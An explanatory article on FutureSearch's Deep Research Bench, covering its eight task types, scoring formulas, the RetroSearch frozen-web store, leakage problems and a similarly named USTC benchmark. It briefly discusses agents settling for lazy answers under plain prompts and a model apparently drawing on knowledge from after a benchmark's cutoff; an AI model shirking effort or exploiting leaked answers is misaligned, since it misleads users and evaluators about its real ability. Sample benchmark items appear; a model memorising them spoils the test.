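# Deep Research Bench: FutureSearch's test of web-research agents on a frozen copy of the web

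## What the benchmark tests, and which benchmark it is

Deep Research Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing how well AI systems do research on the web. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting and research, published it in May 2025. Each task gives an AI agent a job an analyst might get, such as finding a reliable figure or tracing a claim back to its source, and FutureSearch scores the agent against an answer that people worked out beforehand. The first version had 89 tasks of eight types. By June 2026, FutureSearch's public leaderboard covered 169 tasks.

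Agents taking the test search a stored copy of the web, because the live web keeps changing. One sample task in *Deep Research Bench* (2025), by Bosse, Evans and colleagues, is to find the highest reported success rate for an AI agent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. If one model attempted this task on the live web in May and a newer model attempted it in November, the web might have changed in between. Someone might have published a better result, so the newer model would lose credit for a correct answer because the answer on file was out of date. Someone might have put all the reported results into one table, reducing a ten-step search to one step. Or the page with the figure might have disappeared. Nobody could then tell how much of any difference in scores was due to the models and how much to the web. FutureSearch addresses this with RetroSearch, a search service that returns only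 previously stored pages.

GAIA, a 2023 test of general AI assistants, dealt with the same problem by choosing questions with answers that crowdworkers could derive with confidence and that would stay true over time. Bosse and colleagues object that these constraints make the questions contrived. People solve about 90% of even the hardest level in about 20 minutes, and a good score does not measure economically valuable work. The questions still go out of date as information appears on the web or disappears from it. Deep Research Bench uses a frozen copy of the web, so its questions don't need timeless answers and can be the messier ones that clients ask. About 40% of the first set came from FutureSearch's client work. With messier questions, though, careful researchers might disagree on some of the answers.

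Three of the benchmark's authors, Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips, had already tried such questions on the live web. Their 2024 paper, *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*, tested five language models on "messy" research tasks that are routine in finance and consulting. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-preview did substantially better than agents using GPT-4o, and the best agent design could hand parts of a job to subagents. The agents searched the web as it was in September 2024, so models released since then cannot take the same test.

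### Why a forecasting company measures research

Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips founded FutureSearch. Schwarz had been chief technology officer of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, and four more of the paper's eight authors also came from Metaculus, according to FutureSearch's staff page. The company sells six operations: ranking, classifying, researching, merging, removing duplicates and forecasting. It advertises itself mainly as a forecaster.

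An AI forecaster is largely a research agent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the usual design as an ordinary frontier model plus a program that leads it through a long research process. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025), the paper on FutureSearch's sister benchmark for forecasting, also notes that forecasting takes a lot of internet research.

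A later experiment gives some idea of how much a model's research helps its forecasts. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. Each model forecast the answers under two conditions, one in which it did its own research and one in which it got ready-made research summaries and could not search. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 with its own research, the best of the four, and 0.153 with the summaries, which put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three models' scores differed by 0.005 or less between the two conditions. Opus's lead therefore seems to have come from better searching and reading rather than better judgement about the same evidence.

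*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (FutureSearch, 2026) explains that grading a change to a forecasting agent on live questions takes months, and by then the news, the questions and the competing agents have also changed. FutureSearch instead uses pastcasting, in which the agent forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before they happened. FutureSearch argues that the same approach works for research and market analysis, whose quality often becomes clear only long after delivery.

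FutureSearch uses the benchmark in its own work as well as offering it to the public. Liptay and colleagues mention that FutureSearch tuned its agent's system prompt, tools and time management against Deep Research Bench, and the company uses the scores to decide which models power the effort levels of its paid product. The leaderboard ranks other companies' models, so FutureSearch has no model of its own to favor. However, an agent tuned on these tasks may do better on them than on research in general. FutureSearch acknowledges, in discussing its forecasting benchmark, that a team can overfit any benchmark it keeps iterating against.

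Bosse and colleagues acknowledge financial support from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but do not name a grant. Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* entry lists a $606,600 grant from March 2024. Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch benchmark for language model forecasting* page lists that grant under a call for benchmarks of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, part of the funder's work on risks from advanced AI. The grant's stated purpose was a benchmark for forecasting geopolitical events, so it may not have funded Deep Research Bench.

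### The agent that takes the test

A web-research agent is a language model that runs in a loop, searching, reading pages and deciding what to do next until it answers. The benchmark allows any design that alternates between actions and observations, but Bosse and colleagues tested every model with the same one, ReAct (short for "reason and act"). In each turn of the loop, the model writes a thought about what to do, takes an action with one of its tools, and receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returns.

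On the Cybench task, an agent's first thought might be that the test's own website probably has a table of results. Its action would be to search for that table, and the observation would be a list of links with text snippets. In its next thought, the agent might choose the most promising link, which it would then open as its next action. A typical run takes 5 to 15 turns. Deep Research Bench sets a limit of 50 actions, which agents rarely reach.

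The agent has only two tools. One is a Google-style search, which comes with detailed instructions on searching well, such as how to restrict a search to one website or an exact phrase. The other takes a web address and a query and returns up to 65,536 characters of relevant passages, which in practice is enough to return most pages whole. The agent cannot scroll, click or fill in a form, so it may never see a figure that a person with a browser would find in an interactive chart.

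Before each run, a language model picks tips from a list the authors wrote by hand and adds them to the task. The tips are meant to prevent silly failures, such as an agent trying to telephone someone or giving up too soon.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem internally before they reply, often refused when the software asked them to "generate a thought". The authors suspect that the developers had guarded these models against users who try to extract their private reasoning. The authors therefore removed the written thought from the loop for these models, which instead reasoned unseen while choosing their next action. Some reasoning models worked with both versions and did no worse with the shorter loop. This is some evidence that the test was comparable for the two groups of models.

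### Plain prompts

Bosse and colleagues chose low elicitation, meaning that they put little effort into getting a model's best performance out of it. Their prompts set the task, generally in a few sentences, without urging the model to be exhaustive or describing what an excellent answer would look like.

This matters because many of the tasks have a lazy solution. An agent asked for datasets on the number of big AI laboratories in China can return whatever is on the first page of search results and technically have done what it was told. A diligent researcher would keep looking, because the only way to know whether something better exists is to look for it.

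Deep Research Bench leaves the choice to the model for two reasons. People who type a research question into a chatbot rarely add instructions about thoroughness, so plain prompts are closer to real use. Plain prompts also show whether a model looks for the best answer without being told to or settles for an acceptable one, which the paper considers relevant to AI safety.

"Low" is relative here. One of the roughly ten sentences in the sample prompt for the Cybench task asks for the most reliable answer the agent can find, and the tips also mildly encourage effort. But most of the prompt covers what counts as a source and how to format the answer, and very little of it concerns effort.

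The method does not measure how well the same models would do with prompts that pushed them harder. A poor score may mean that a model could not find the answer or that it did not try very hard, and the score alone does not separate the two. FutureSearch limits its 2025 findings to low elicitation, meaning plain prompts, acknowledges that other prompts might produce significantly better results, and leaves high elicitation to future work. Plain prompts also make grading more subjective, because a model that was not told what the ideal answer should contain may give a reasonable answer to a slightly different question.

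### The other benchmark

In June 2025, a month after FutureSearch's paper, a group at the University of Science and Technology of China and the company Metastone Technology released an unrelated benchmark called DeepResearch Bench. It grades long written reports and is called the USTC report benchmark from here on.

For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for deep research and sorted them by topic. Experts with doctorates or at least five years' experience then wrote 100 tasks, 50 in Chinese and 50 in English, spread over 22 fields in the same proportions as the queries. Du, Xu and colleagues describe the tasks as PhD-level. They hold that a definitive right answer to such open-ended questions is almost impossible to establish, so they built two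 grading methods that don't need one.

The first, RACE, compares reports. For each task a language model acting as judge draws up criteria under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth of insight, instruction-following and readability. It also decides how much each should count. It then marks two reports against every criterion, the one under test and a reference report on the same question. The final score, on a scale of 100, is

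score = 100 × target ÷ (target + reference)

where "target" and "reference" are the weighted marks of the two reports. Two equally good reports score 50. The authors brought in the reference because a judge that saw only one report tended to give high marks to everything. The references came from Google's Gemini Deep Research as it stood in April 2025, and that product's own entry in the 2025 results got 48.88, close to parity, as one would expect.

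According to the project page of *DeepResearch Bench*, RACE, which uses a language model as judge, agreed with human experts about which of two reports was better 71% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 68% of the time, so RACE did about as well as a comparison with human judgments can show. The check covered only the Chinese tasks and four agents.

FACT, the second method, checks citations. A language model extracts each statement in a report along with the web address cited for it, removes duplicates, and judges whether the page supports the statement. A supported statement can still be false if the page is wrong. FACT reports citation accuracy, which is the share of citations that are supported, and the average number of supported citations per report. In 2025, Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity Deep Research averaged 31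 with 90% accuracy.

Unlike Deep Research Bench, neither method compares a report with a known answer. Under FutureSearch's rules, one correct number with a good source can earn full marks, though it would fail as a report. But a thorough and readable report with a wrong figure could do well under RACE if the judge did not notice the error. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) makes a related criticism of the USTC report benchmark, that a grade for the final report alone does not adequately reflect how well a model reasons and looks for information.

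Two similar-looking scores from 2026 show how easy it is to confuse the benchmarks. In June, the top agent on FutureSearch's leaderboard, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had a score of 0.553. This is an average of marks for agreement with answers that people had worked out, where 1 is a perfect match. In September, the Meituan LongCat team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gave its system's score on the USTC report benchmark as 55.25. This means that a judge gave LongCat's reports roughly 23% higher marks than reports Gemini had written 17 months earlier, not that 55% of anything was correct. The 55.25 also isn't strictly comparable with 2025 scores on the USTC benchmark, because the judge had changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5.

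The spelling of the name does not show which benchmark a writer means. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, presents FutureSearch's data under the one-word name *DeepResearchBench*, and the LongCat team uses the same word for the USTC report benchmark. (Epoch AI also describes the models as instructed to be as comprehensive as possible, which does not match the plain prompting in FutureSearch's paper.) The score scale is not a reliable guide either, because FutureSearch sometimes writes its scores as percentages. The method is a safer clue, because RACE and FACT belong to the USTC report benchmark and RetroSearch belongs to FutureSearch's.

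## The eight kinds of task and how answers are scored

Each question in Deep Research Bench is called an instance and belongs to one of eight task types. About 40% of the first 89 instances came from client work. Another 25% or so were based on published analyses, such as Epoch AI's data on AI models or a study by the consultancy Deloitte. Bosse and colleagues blocked the page containing each analysis, so the agents had to reach the same result by their own research. They came up with the remaining 35% themselves, choosing questions they found interesting, suitably hard and typical of real research, with the possible exception of one about Pokémon. They expected most later instances to come from client work.

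| Task type | Instances in 2025 | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find Number | 18 | The total number of Class II medical device recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration | 0 or 1 |
| Find Dataset | 12 | Data on how many companies went public at $5 or more a share in each year from 1980 to 2024 | Recall |
| Find Original Source | 11 | The origin of a newspaper's claim that AI-generated propaganda is almost as persuasive as real propaganda | 0 or 1 |
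| Validate Claim | 12 | The probability that Tesla announced a hydrogen car called the Model H | Closeness to a human analyst's probability |
| Derive Number | 10 | The months between the release of Google's PaLM 540B and that of the first open-weights model to beat it on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0 or 1 |
| Gather Evidence | 9 | The key evidence on how large language models affect the environment | Recall |
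| Populate Reference Class | 10 | All major AI datacenters in the US, whether running, under construction or planned | F1 or recall |
| Compile Dataset | 7 | US software developer jobs in each year from 2019 to 2023, with sources and yearly changes | F1 or recall |

### Single answers

Find Number is harder than it looks because the web is full of numbers that are nearly right, such as credible figures that are out of date or use a slightly different definition. To score 1, an agent must return the correct number, quote a passage from the source that supports it, and use a source at least as reliable as the one behind the answer on file. A correct number from a less reliable source scores 0.

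The agent may also report that it could not find the number. This is the right answer in instances where no reliable source exists, but otherwise it scores 0, the same as a wrong number. A reader of the company's LessWrong post on the results objected that a plausible false figure can do more harm than no figure. FutureSearch (2025) replied with an estimate, from a look through the results, that 70–80% of failures on Find Number were wrong assertions rather than failures to give an answer, a difference the score does not show.

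In Find Original Source, the agent gets a claim and a page that repeats it, and must find where the claim began. The prompt defines a source as original if its information can't be traced to another page. If a blog repeats a Reuters story about a US government announcement, the original source is probably the government's page, not Reuters. The hard part is knowing when to stop, because a page that looks like the original may cite an older one. The agent scores 1 if the web address it submits is on a list of acceptable answers.

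In a Derive Number task, the agent must calculate an unpublished figure from published ones. In the PaLM example, it has to identify the first open model to beat PaLM, find both release dates, and count the months between them. The prompt forbids estimates, so every input must come from a source. The answer must be exactly right or, in some instances, within a reasonable range.

Bosse and colleagues make a slip in explaining why Derive Number is hard. They write that its failure rate is the failure rate on Find Number raised to the power of the number of figures needed. That would make the harder task easier, because an agent that fails to find a number 30% of the time would fail on three numbers only 2.7% of the time. The success rates should be multiplied instead. If the agent finds each number 70% of the time, and the searches are independent, it finds all three 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of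 the time. Their practical conclusion, that a good agent looks for a formula with fewer unknowns, still holds. With two numbers to find instead of three, the same agent would succeed 49% of the time.

None of these three types gives partial credit. An agent that finds two of the three numbers scores the same as one that finds none. The authors hope to make up for this with enough instances to show finer differences, but Derive Number has only ten, so answering one more correctly in both runs raises an agent's score for that type by 0.1.

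### Lists

The other types, apart from Validate Claim, ask for several items. For Find Dataset and Gather Evidence, the score is recall:

recall = required items found ÷ items required

Recall doesn't penalize wrong or useless items, so an agent could score well by returning everything it found. To prevent this, most instances limit the number of items. The authors choose required items that any reasonable answer of that length should include. For example, a question about a company's current projects might allow 15 items and require the three most prominent. The authors choose those three and acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

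In Find Dataset, searching for the question's key words usually fails. The agent may first have to read about the field to learn its technical terms and respected data providers. It also has to keep looking after it finds something passable, and remember good early results when it writes its answer. Gather Evidence is harder in all these respects. A question about a company may require the agent to list the company's main lines of business and research each one, though the prompt never mentions them. There is often plenty of material on the general topic but very little that bears directly on the question.

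A fuller measure is possible where researchers can draw up a complete list, as they sometimes can for Populate Reference Class and Compile Dataset. It needs a second quantity, precision:

precision = correct items returned ÷ all items returned

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the complete list of datacenters has 10 entries, and an agent returns 12, of which 6 are on the list. Its precision is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 and its recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, so its F1 score is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.55. F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so padding the answer with extra entries does not help. An agent that returned 100 datacenters, including all 10 on the list, would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.1, for an F1 score of about 0.18.

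In Populate Reference Class, the agent must find everything that fits a description, such as every satellite damaged in an accidental collision. Sometimes it is best to check each entry in a full list, as with US government departments that have had security breaches. For satellites, a targeted search may work better. The agent must then verify each candidate, and it has no sure way of knowing when the list is complete. Bosse and colleagues report that these instances can take people hours or days and often leave them unsure whether they have missed something.

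In Compile Dataset tasks, the agent builds a table with specified columns, and FutureSearch compares it row by row with its own table. The easier instances amount to a series of Find Number or Derive Number tasks. In harder ones, the agent also has to decide which rows to include. If asked for the prices of "current top" language models, for instance, it has to decide which models count.

### Probabilities, and agents without tools

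In Validate Claim, the agent estimates how likely a claim is to be true. For the claim about the Model H, the prompt links to a page that presents the car as Tesla's plan, so the agent has to decide how far to trust that page. When several sources agree, it also has to consider whether they did so independently or copied one another. Many claims are also open to interpretation. One is that a typical ChatGPT query uses at least ten times as much energy as a typical Google search, and whether that is true may depend on the period, the region and which uses of energy one counts.

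FutureSearch compares the agent's probability, *a*, with the probability that human analysts gave, *h*:

score = 1 − |a − h| ÷ max(h, 1 − h)

The divisor is the largest possible distance from *h*, so the worst possible answer scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. If the analysts gave the Model H a 5% chance and an agent gave it 30%, the distance would be 0.25 and the largest possible distance 0.95. The agent would score 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, which is high for an estimate six times the analysts' own.

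An agent that knows nothing can also get at least half marks under this rule by always answering 0.5. When *h* is 0.5 or more, its score is 1 − (*h* − 0.5) ÷ *h*, which simplifies to 0.5 ÷ *h*. Since *h* cannot exceed 1, the score is at least 0.5. The same holds for *h* below 0.5, with 1 − *h* in place of *h*. The agent would get about 0.53 on the Model H claim, and full marks on any claim that the analysts also put at 0.5.

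This matters for the benchmark's toolless control, in which a model answers each task from memory in one prompt, without searching. The control is meant to show how much of a score comes from what the model already knew or guessed. On most task types the models did worse without tools, and they could barely do the Derive Number and Gather Evidence tasks. On Validate Claim, however, they averaged 0.61 without tools, compared with 0.62 for agents that searched the live web.

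Bosse and colleagues suggest two explanations and do not choose between them. The models may have remembered the topics from their training, or they may have been good at judging whether a claim sounds true. Stronger models did better than weaker ones even without tools, which fits both explanations. OpenAI's o3 did consistently well although, according to the authors, its training data ended in December 2023, and they found no strong link between how recent a model's training data was and its score without tools. These results are weak evidence against the memory explanation, at least for recent facts.

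An agent needs neither ability to reach 0.61. Always answering 0.5 would produce that average if the analysts' probabilities were typically about 0.18 or 0.82, which is quite possible for a set of mostly settled claims. But the generous scoring rule does not explain why searching helped so little, since an agent that searched well could have scored far above 0.62. In 2025, then, better models scored higher on Validate Claim, but the task hardly tested web research.

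### Answers and graders that can be wrong

Validate Claim scores an agent on how closely its probability matches the analysts', not on whether the claim is true. Suppose a claim is false, the analysts put its probability at 0.30, and a better researcher puts it at 0.02. The better researcher scores 0.60, while an agent that agrees with the analysts scores 1. FutureSearch's forecasting benchmark instead compares probabilities with what happened, so 0.02 would easily beat 0.30 on a yes-or-no question whose answer turned out to be no. FutureSearch concedes that a superhuman agent could score lower than a worse one on Validate Claim, but considers this a necessary complication of including questions whose true answer is unclear or unknown.

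The problem also affects lists. If two of the six "wrong" entries in the datacenter example were real datacenters that the researchers had overlooked, a corrected list would have 12 entries. The agent would have found 8 of them, and its F1 score would be 0.67 instead of 0.55. As agents improve, more of their apparent mistakes may be correct answers that the researchers missed.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts get answers wrong in a related task, checking the claims in long AI-written research reports. PhD-level specialists checked reports on questions from their own fields. Among the claims, the researchers hid some with known answers, and about four-fifths of these contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The researchers then had AI agents check the same claims. When an agent disagreed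 with the answer on file, it had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds of this, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%.

These figures are not an error rate for Deep Research Bench. The specialists in the experiment had to work through 40 sampled claims per report, whereas FutureSearch's staff worked out answers to single questions, many of them for paying clients. But the experiment does give reason to doubt that expertise alone makes an answer reliable. It also suggests a remedy, which is to correct the answers on file before scoring an agent that has challenged them, as Huang and colleagues do. Bosse and colleagues describe no such step, although FutureSearch did revise a few tasks after the paper came out.

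Language models also do part of the grading. Some of this work is clerical, such as recognizing that "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" are the same place, which a program that compares text letter by letter would miss. A model also judges whether the agent's source is at least as reliable as the one on file, and reasonable graders could disagree about that. On Find Number, this judgment can change a score from 1 to 0. Bosse and colleagues name the model graders as a further source of noise, but they do not report how often the graders agree with people. The USTC team did measure this for the judge in its report benchmark. FutureSearch's graders have a narrower job, though, because they compare an answer with one already on file rather than assess a whole report.

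### One average from eight types

FutureSearch says the leaderboard's overall score is calculated by averaging scores within each task type first and then across all tasks, which seems to mean that each type counts equally. If so, a Compile Dataset instance in the 2025 set would have about two and a half times the weight of a Find Number instance, because there were 7 Compile Dataset instances and 18 Find Number instances.

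Bosse and colleagues say it is invalid to compare scores between types. If an agent scores higher on Find Number than on Derive Number, this does not show that it is better at finding numbers than at deriving them, because the instances are too different. Two agents can still be ranked by their averages, since both face the same kinds of task, but the ranking treats a gain of 0.1 on one type as equal to a gain of 0.1 on any other. The scales differ so much that this is only a convention. An agent that always answered 0.5 on Validate Claim would add at least 0.06 to its average over the eight types, while an agent that gave no answer on Find Number would generally score zero there. Bosse and colleagues do not discuss this, but they do publish the scores for each type, which are more useful to a reader with a particular job in mind.

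The average score combines the share of exact answers, the share of required items found, F1 scores and the closeness of two probabilities, so an agent with a score of 0.55 might be right much more or much less than 55% of the time. FutureSearch's *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?* nonetheless describes scores of 0.531 and 0.55 as 53.1% and 55% "accuracy".

Some evidence suggests that the average does not track what users like. *DR-Arena* (2026), which presents a rival automated test, compares several benchmarks with LMSYS Search Arena, a ranking of search-enabled models based on human preferences. Deep Research Bench had a correlation of −0.86 with the preference scores and −0.90 with the ranking, apparently across six models, so the models that people preferred tended to do worse on FutureSearch's tasks. Six models is a very small sample, and FutureSearch runs each model in its own simple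 agent, which may behave quite differently from the product that people voted on. Preferences also don't measure accuracy. Bosse and colleagues had already suggested that people who favor "deep research" products may want more background rather than more accurate answers. Still, one would expect better models to do better on both measures, and nobody has yet tested an explanation for such a strong negative correlation.

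### Private tasks

Bosse and colleagues published one full prompt for each task type and kept the rest of the set private. Public tasks could end up in the training data of later models, which might then recall the answers instead of finding them. Keeping the tasks private doesn't fully prevent this. A quarter of the first set came from published analyses, so those answers were already on the public web, and a model may have been trained on them even though the agent cannot open the pages.

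Outsiders cannot check the answers, and anyone who wants to run an agent on the benchmark has to write to FutureSearch. Epoch AI's listing reuses FutureSearch's scores, so it is not an independent check. With the code in FutureSearch's *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy*, anyone can download each model's average score and redo the comparisons of price and performance, but not the grading. The code selects models with results on at least 150 different instances, out of a set of 169 by June 2026, so two models in the comparison may not have been tested on exactly the same instances.

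FutureSearch is more open with its forecasting questions, and has released all 2,386 from its latest forecasting benchmark for anyone to download. New questions can be written as events happen, and nobody has to work out the answers by hand. Replacing a research task that took someone two days is more work, which is probably a good reason to keep it private.

### The noise ceiling

Bosse and colleagues estimate that even a perfect agent would score only around 0.8 out of 1, which they call the noise ceiling. They attribute the missing 0.2 to subjective judgments, possible errors in the reference answers and the use of language models in grading. They also believe that a smart generalist with ample time would reach this ceiling. Both estimates rest on their familiarity with the tasks. They describe the 0.8 as a rough sense and report no trial in which people took the test without having seen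 the answers.

The measure of AI progress depends heavily on the estimated ceiling of 0.8. The best agent in the paper scored 0.51, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.27. FutureSearch calculates very crudely that AI had closed about 45% of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and a capable human researcher in one year, by dividing (0.51 − 0.27) by (0.80 − 0.27). With a ceiling of 0.9 the answer would be 38%, and with a ceiling of 0.7 it would be 56%. The 0.8 estimate is for the 89 instances of May 2025. FutureSearch has since changed some of the tasks and added many more, so the ceiling for the 2026 scores could be higher or lower.

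## How RetroSearch freezes the web, and what still leaks through

RetroSearch can only return pages that FutureSearch has already stored, so a retro run depends first of all on what went into the store.

### Building the store

When FutureSearch creates a task, a program collects pages for it in two phases. It first searches for background on the subject, uses the results to draw up search strategies, and breaks each strategy into narrower searches. For the task "List the most notable cybersecurity incidents between 2015 and 2024", Bosse and colleagues mention strategies such as looking for major ransomware attacks, annual security reports and estimates of financial damage. In the second phase, the program downloads the pages through ScraperAPI, a commercial scraping service. It keeps the raw HTML and also converts each page to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings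 and links. Agents read Markdown in live runs too, so the format favors neither kind of run.

Bosse and colleagues wanted a large, varied store of pages with as much irrelevant material as a real search turns up. This is one reason they avoided the simpler method of letting an agent research each task and storing whatever it opened. The other is that such a store might favor agents that search in the same way. The median number of pages per instance ranges from about 10,000 for Validate Claim to 111,000 for Gather Evidence, where the largest instance has 189,000. Even Find Number has a median of about 15,000, although a single good search can answer some of its questions.

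An agent can also open pages that FutureSearch stored for other tasks, as long as their snapshots fall within a set time window. This fills some gaps, and the set of pages available for an old task can grow if FutureSearch crawls for new tasks within the same window.

### One query from start to finish

When an agent working on the Cybench task searches for a table of results, RetroSearch sends the query to Serper, a service that returns Google's current results in machine-readable form. RetroSearch then looks for each result's page in FutureSearch's store, falling back on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It removes any result that has no stored page. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model, writes a new snippet for each remaining page, and the agent receives the list in Google's usual format.

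The new snippets are necessary because Google's own describe the current page and might include a newer figure. But Gemini writes them using only text from the first 5,096 characters of the stored page, whereas Google often quotes the passage that matches the query. An agent might therefore skip a long report because the figure it needs is on page 40.

Bosse and colleagues report that many important sites, including most news sources, block Common Crawl's crawler, so the archive helps less than its size suggests. Research on current events therefore depends mostly on what FutureSearch stored itself.

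### Live and retro scores compared

Bosse and colleagues tested the frozen copy by running eleven models on all 89 tasks, twice with the live web and twice with RetroSearch. They gathered the results within two months so that the live web would not differ much from the frozen copy.

| Model | Live | Retro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
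| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the eleven models did worse on the frozen web, and the average score across all eleven fell by about 0.03. Bosse and colleagues offer three possible reasons: random variation between runs, pages missing from the store, and changes in the live web during the two months, which they expect to be small. Random variation should raise about as many scores as it lowers, so it alone would cause nine or more of the eleven to fall only about 3% of the time. Missing pages are a more likely explanation for much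 of the drop, and the poorer snippets may also have contributed.

The models rank in broadly the same order on the live and frozen web. The rank correlation between the two columns, which would be 1 if the order were identical, is about 0.92. It is that high mostly because of the wide gap between strong and weak models. Among the five models with the best live scores, the correlation is only about 0.36. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking scored 0.03 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the live web and 0.07 lower on the frozen one. RetroSearch can therefore show that o3 is a better researcher than Mistral Small, but this test gives no reason to trust its ranking of models with similar scores.

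FutureSearch treats the retro scores as official because nobody can repeat a live run under the same conditions. However, it used live scores to estimate that AI had closed 45% of the gap with human researchers. The retro scores give (0.46 − 0.23) ÷ (0.80 − 0.23), or 40%, assuming that a perfect agent would still score 0.8 on the frozen web. A perfect agent might score less if pages are missing.

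### Old pages in today's order

RetroSearch freezes the pages but not the order of search results, which comes from Google on the day of the run. If an obscure report becomes the standard source on its subject a few months after the snapshot, Google will rank it higher, and a model tested later will find it sooner than a model tested at the start. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this kind of leak, but they assumed its effect was minimal, took no steps to prevent it, and left measuring it for later.

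*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) criticizes RetroSearch on this point and adds that the same query can return different results in different runs. It presents a rival forecasting benchmark, FABench, which ranks its archived pages using only the archive.

Another drift would hurt later models. As people publish new pages, more of Google's results will be missing from the store, and RetroSearch will remove them. Bosse and colleagues do not describe any way of replacing them, so a model tested in 2026 may get a shorter list for the same query than one tested in 2025. It is not clear whether this outweighs the benefit of better-ordered results. FutureSearch could find out by rerunning an old model on unchanged tasks.

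### Missing pages and missing obstacles

If the store lacks a page with key information, every agent may fail the task however well it searches. Missing pages can also make a task easier, which is harder to notice, if they are the out-of-date tables and unreliable blog posts that would have misled an agent on the live web. Bosse and colleagues worry particularly about this second problem, because it is easy to predict and include the pages that lead to a right answer, but hard to predict all the paths to wrong ones.

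They address this with the wide, recursive crawl. The lower retro scores suggest that in 2025 losing useful pages hurt agents more than losing misleading ones helped them. That might not hold for later agents. Bosse and colleagues think better agents will probably take more predictable routes to the answer, but they concede that the store could lack the pages needed for a new and unexpected way of solving a task.

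It is hard to tell from a low score whether RetroSearch was missing a page or the agent was weak. On FutureSearch's second forecasting benchmark, which also uses RetroSearch, Liptay and colleagues ran a Claude Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers could not tell whether RetroSearch lacked critical information, the question was too hard for the agent, or something unlikely had happened.

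On the live web, sites go down or block automated visitors, and an agent has to find the information elsewhere. RetroSearch serves its stored pages reliably, so it hardly tests this skill. This should make retro runs easier than live ones, yet most scores fell, so it was probably a minor factor in 2025. Live agents also had help from ScraperAPI, which they could use when a page did not load.

### Models that remember later events

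Freezing the web doesn't remove what a model learned in training. A model released a year after the snapshot may be able to answer a task without searching, which the toolless control is meant to detect. Newer training data can also lower a model's score, for instance if the model reports a Cybench record set after the snapshot.

Bosse and colleagues expect to deal with this by occasionally making new snapshots and retesting all the models. The problem does not affect comparisons between two agent designs that use the same model, since both have the same memory.

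This has already happened on the second forecasting benchmark, whose questions date from October 2025. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, with training data up to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the questions were open for forecasting. Another version of their paper concludes that the model cannot be evaluated on this benchmark.

### Date filters, the usual alternative

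An easier way to recreate the past is to search the live web with a date filter, such as Google's "before:" operator. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* argues that even a slight hint of later events spoils a forecasting test, and that date filters let many through. Sites update old articles, and later events can affect both the search snippets and which results appear.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured leakage through search engines' date filters. They took 393 Metaculus forecasting questions with known outcomes and used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question and used a language model to rate how much each page revealed. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and at least one contained a strong clue or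 the answer itself for 71%. DuckDuckGo's date filter leaked more, at 55% and 81%.

The later information got in by four routes:

- **Updates.** One question, from 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database from 2017 that its publisher had kept updating through 2023.
- **Sidebars.** For the same question, a 2016 article came with a link to a story about a launch in December 2023.
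- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that there had not been one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much these leaks improve forecasts, using the Brier score. For *N* yes-or-no questions, it is

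Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

where *p* is the forecast probability of "yes", and *y* is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 0.5 gives 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If an event has a true probability *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

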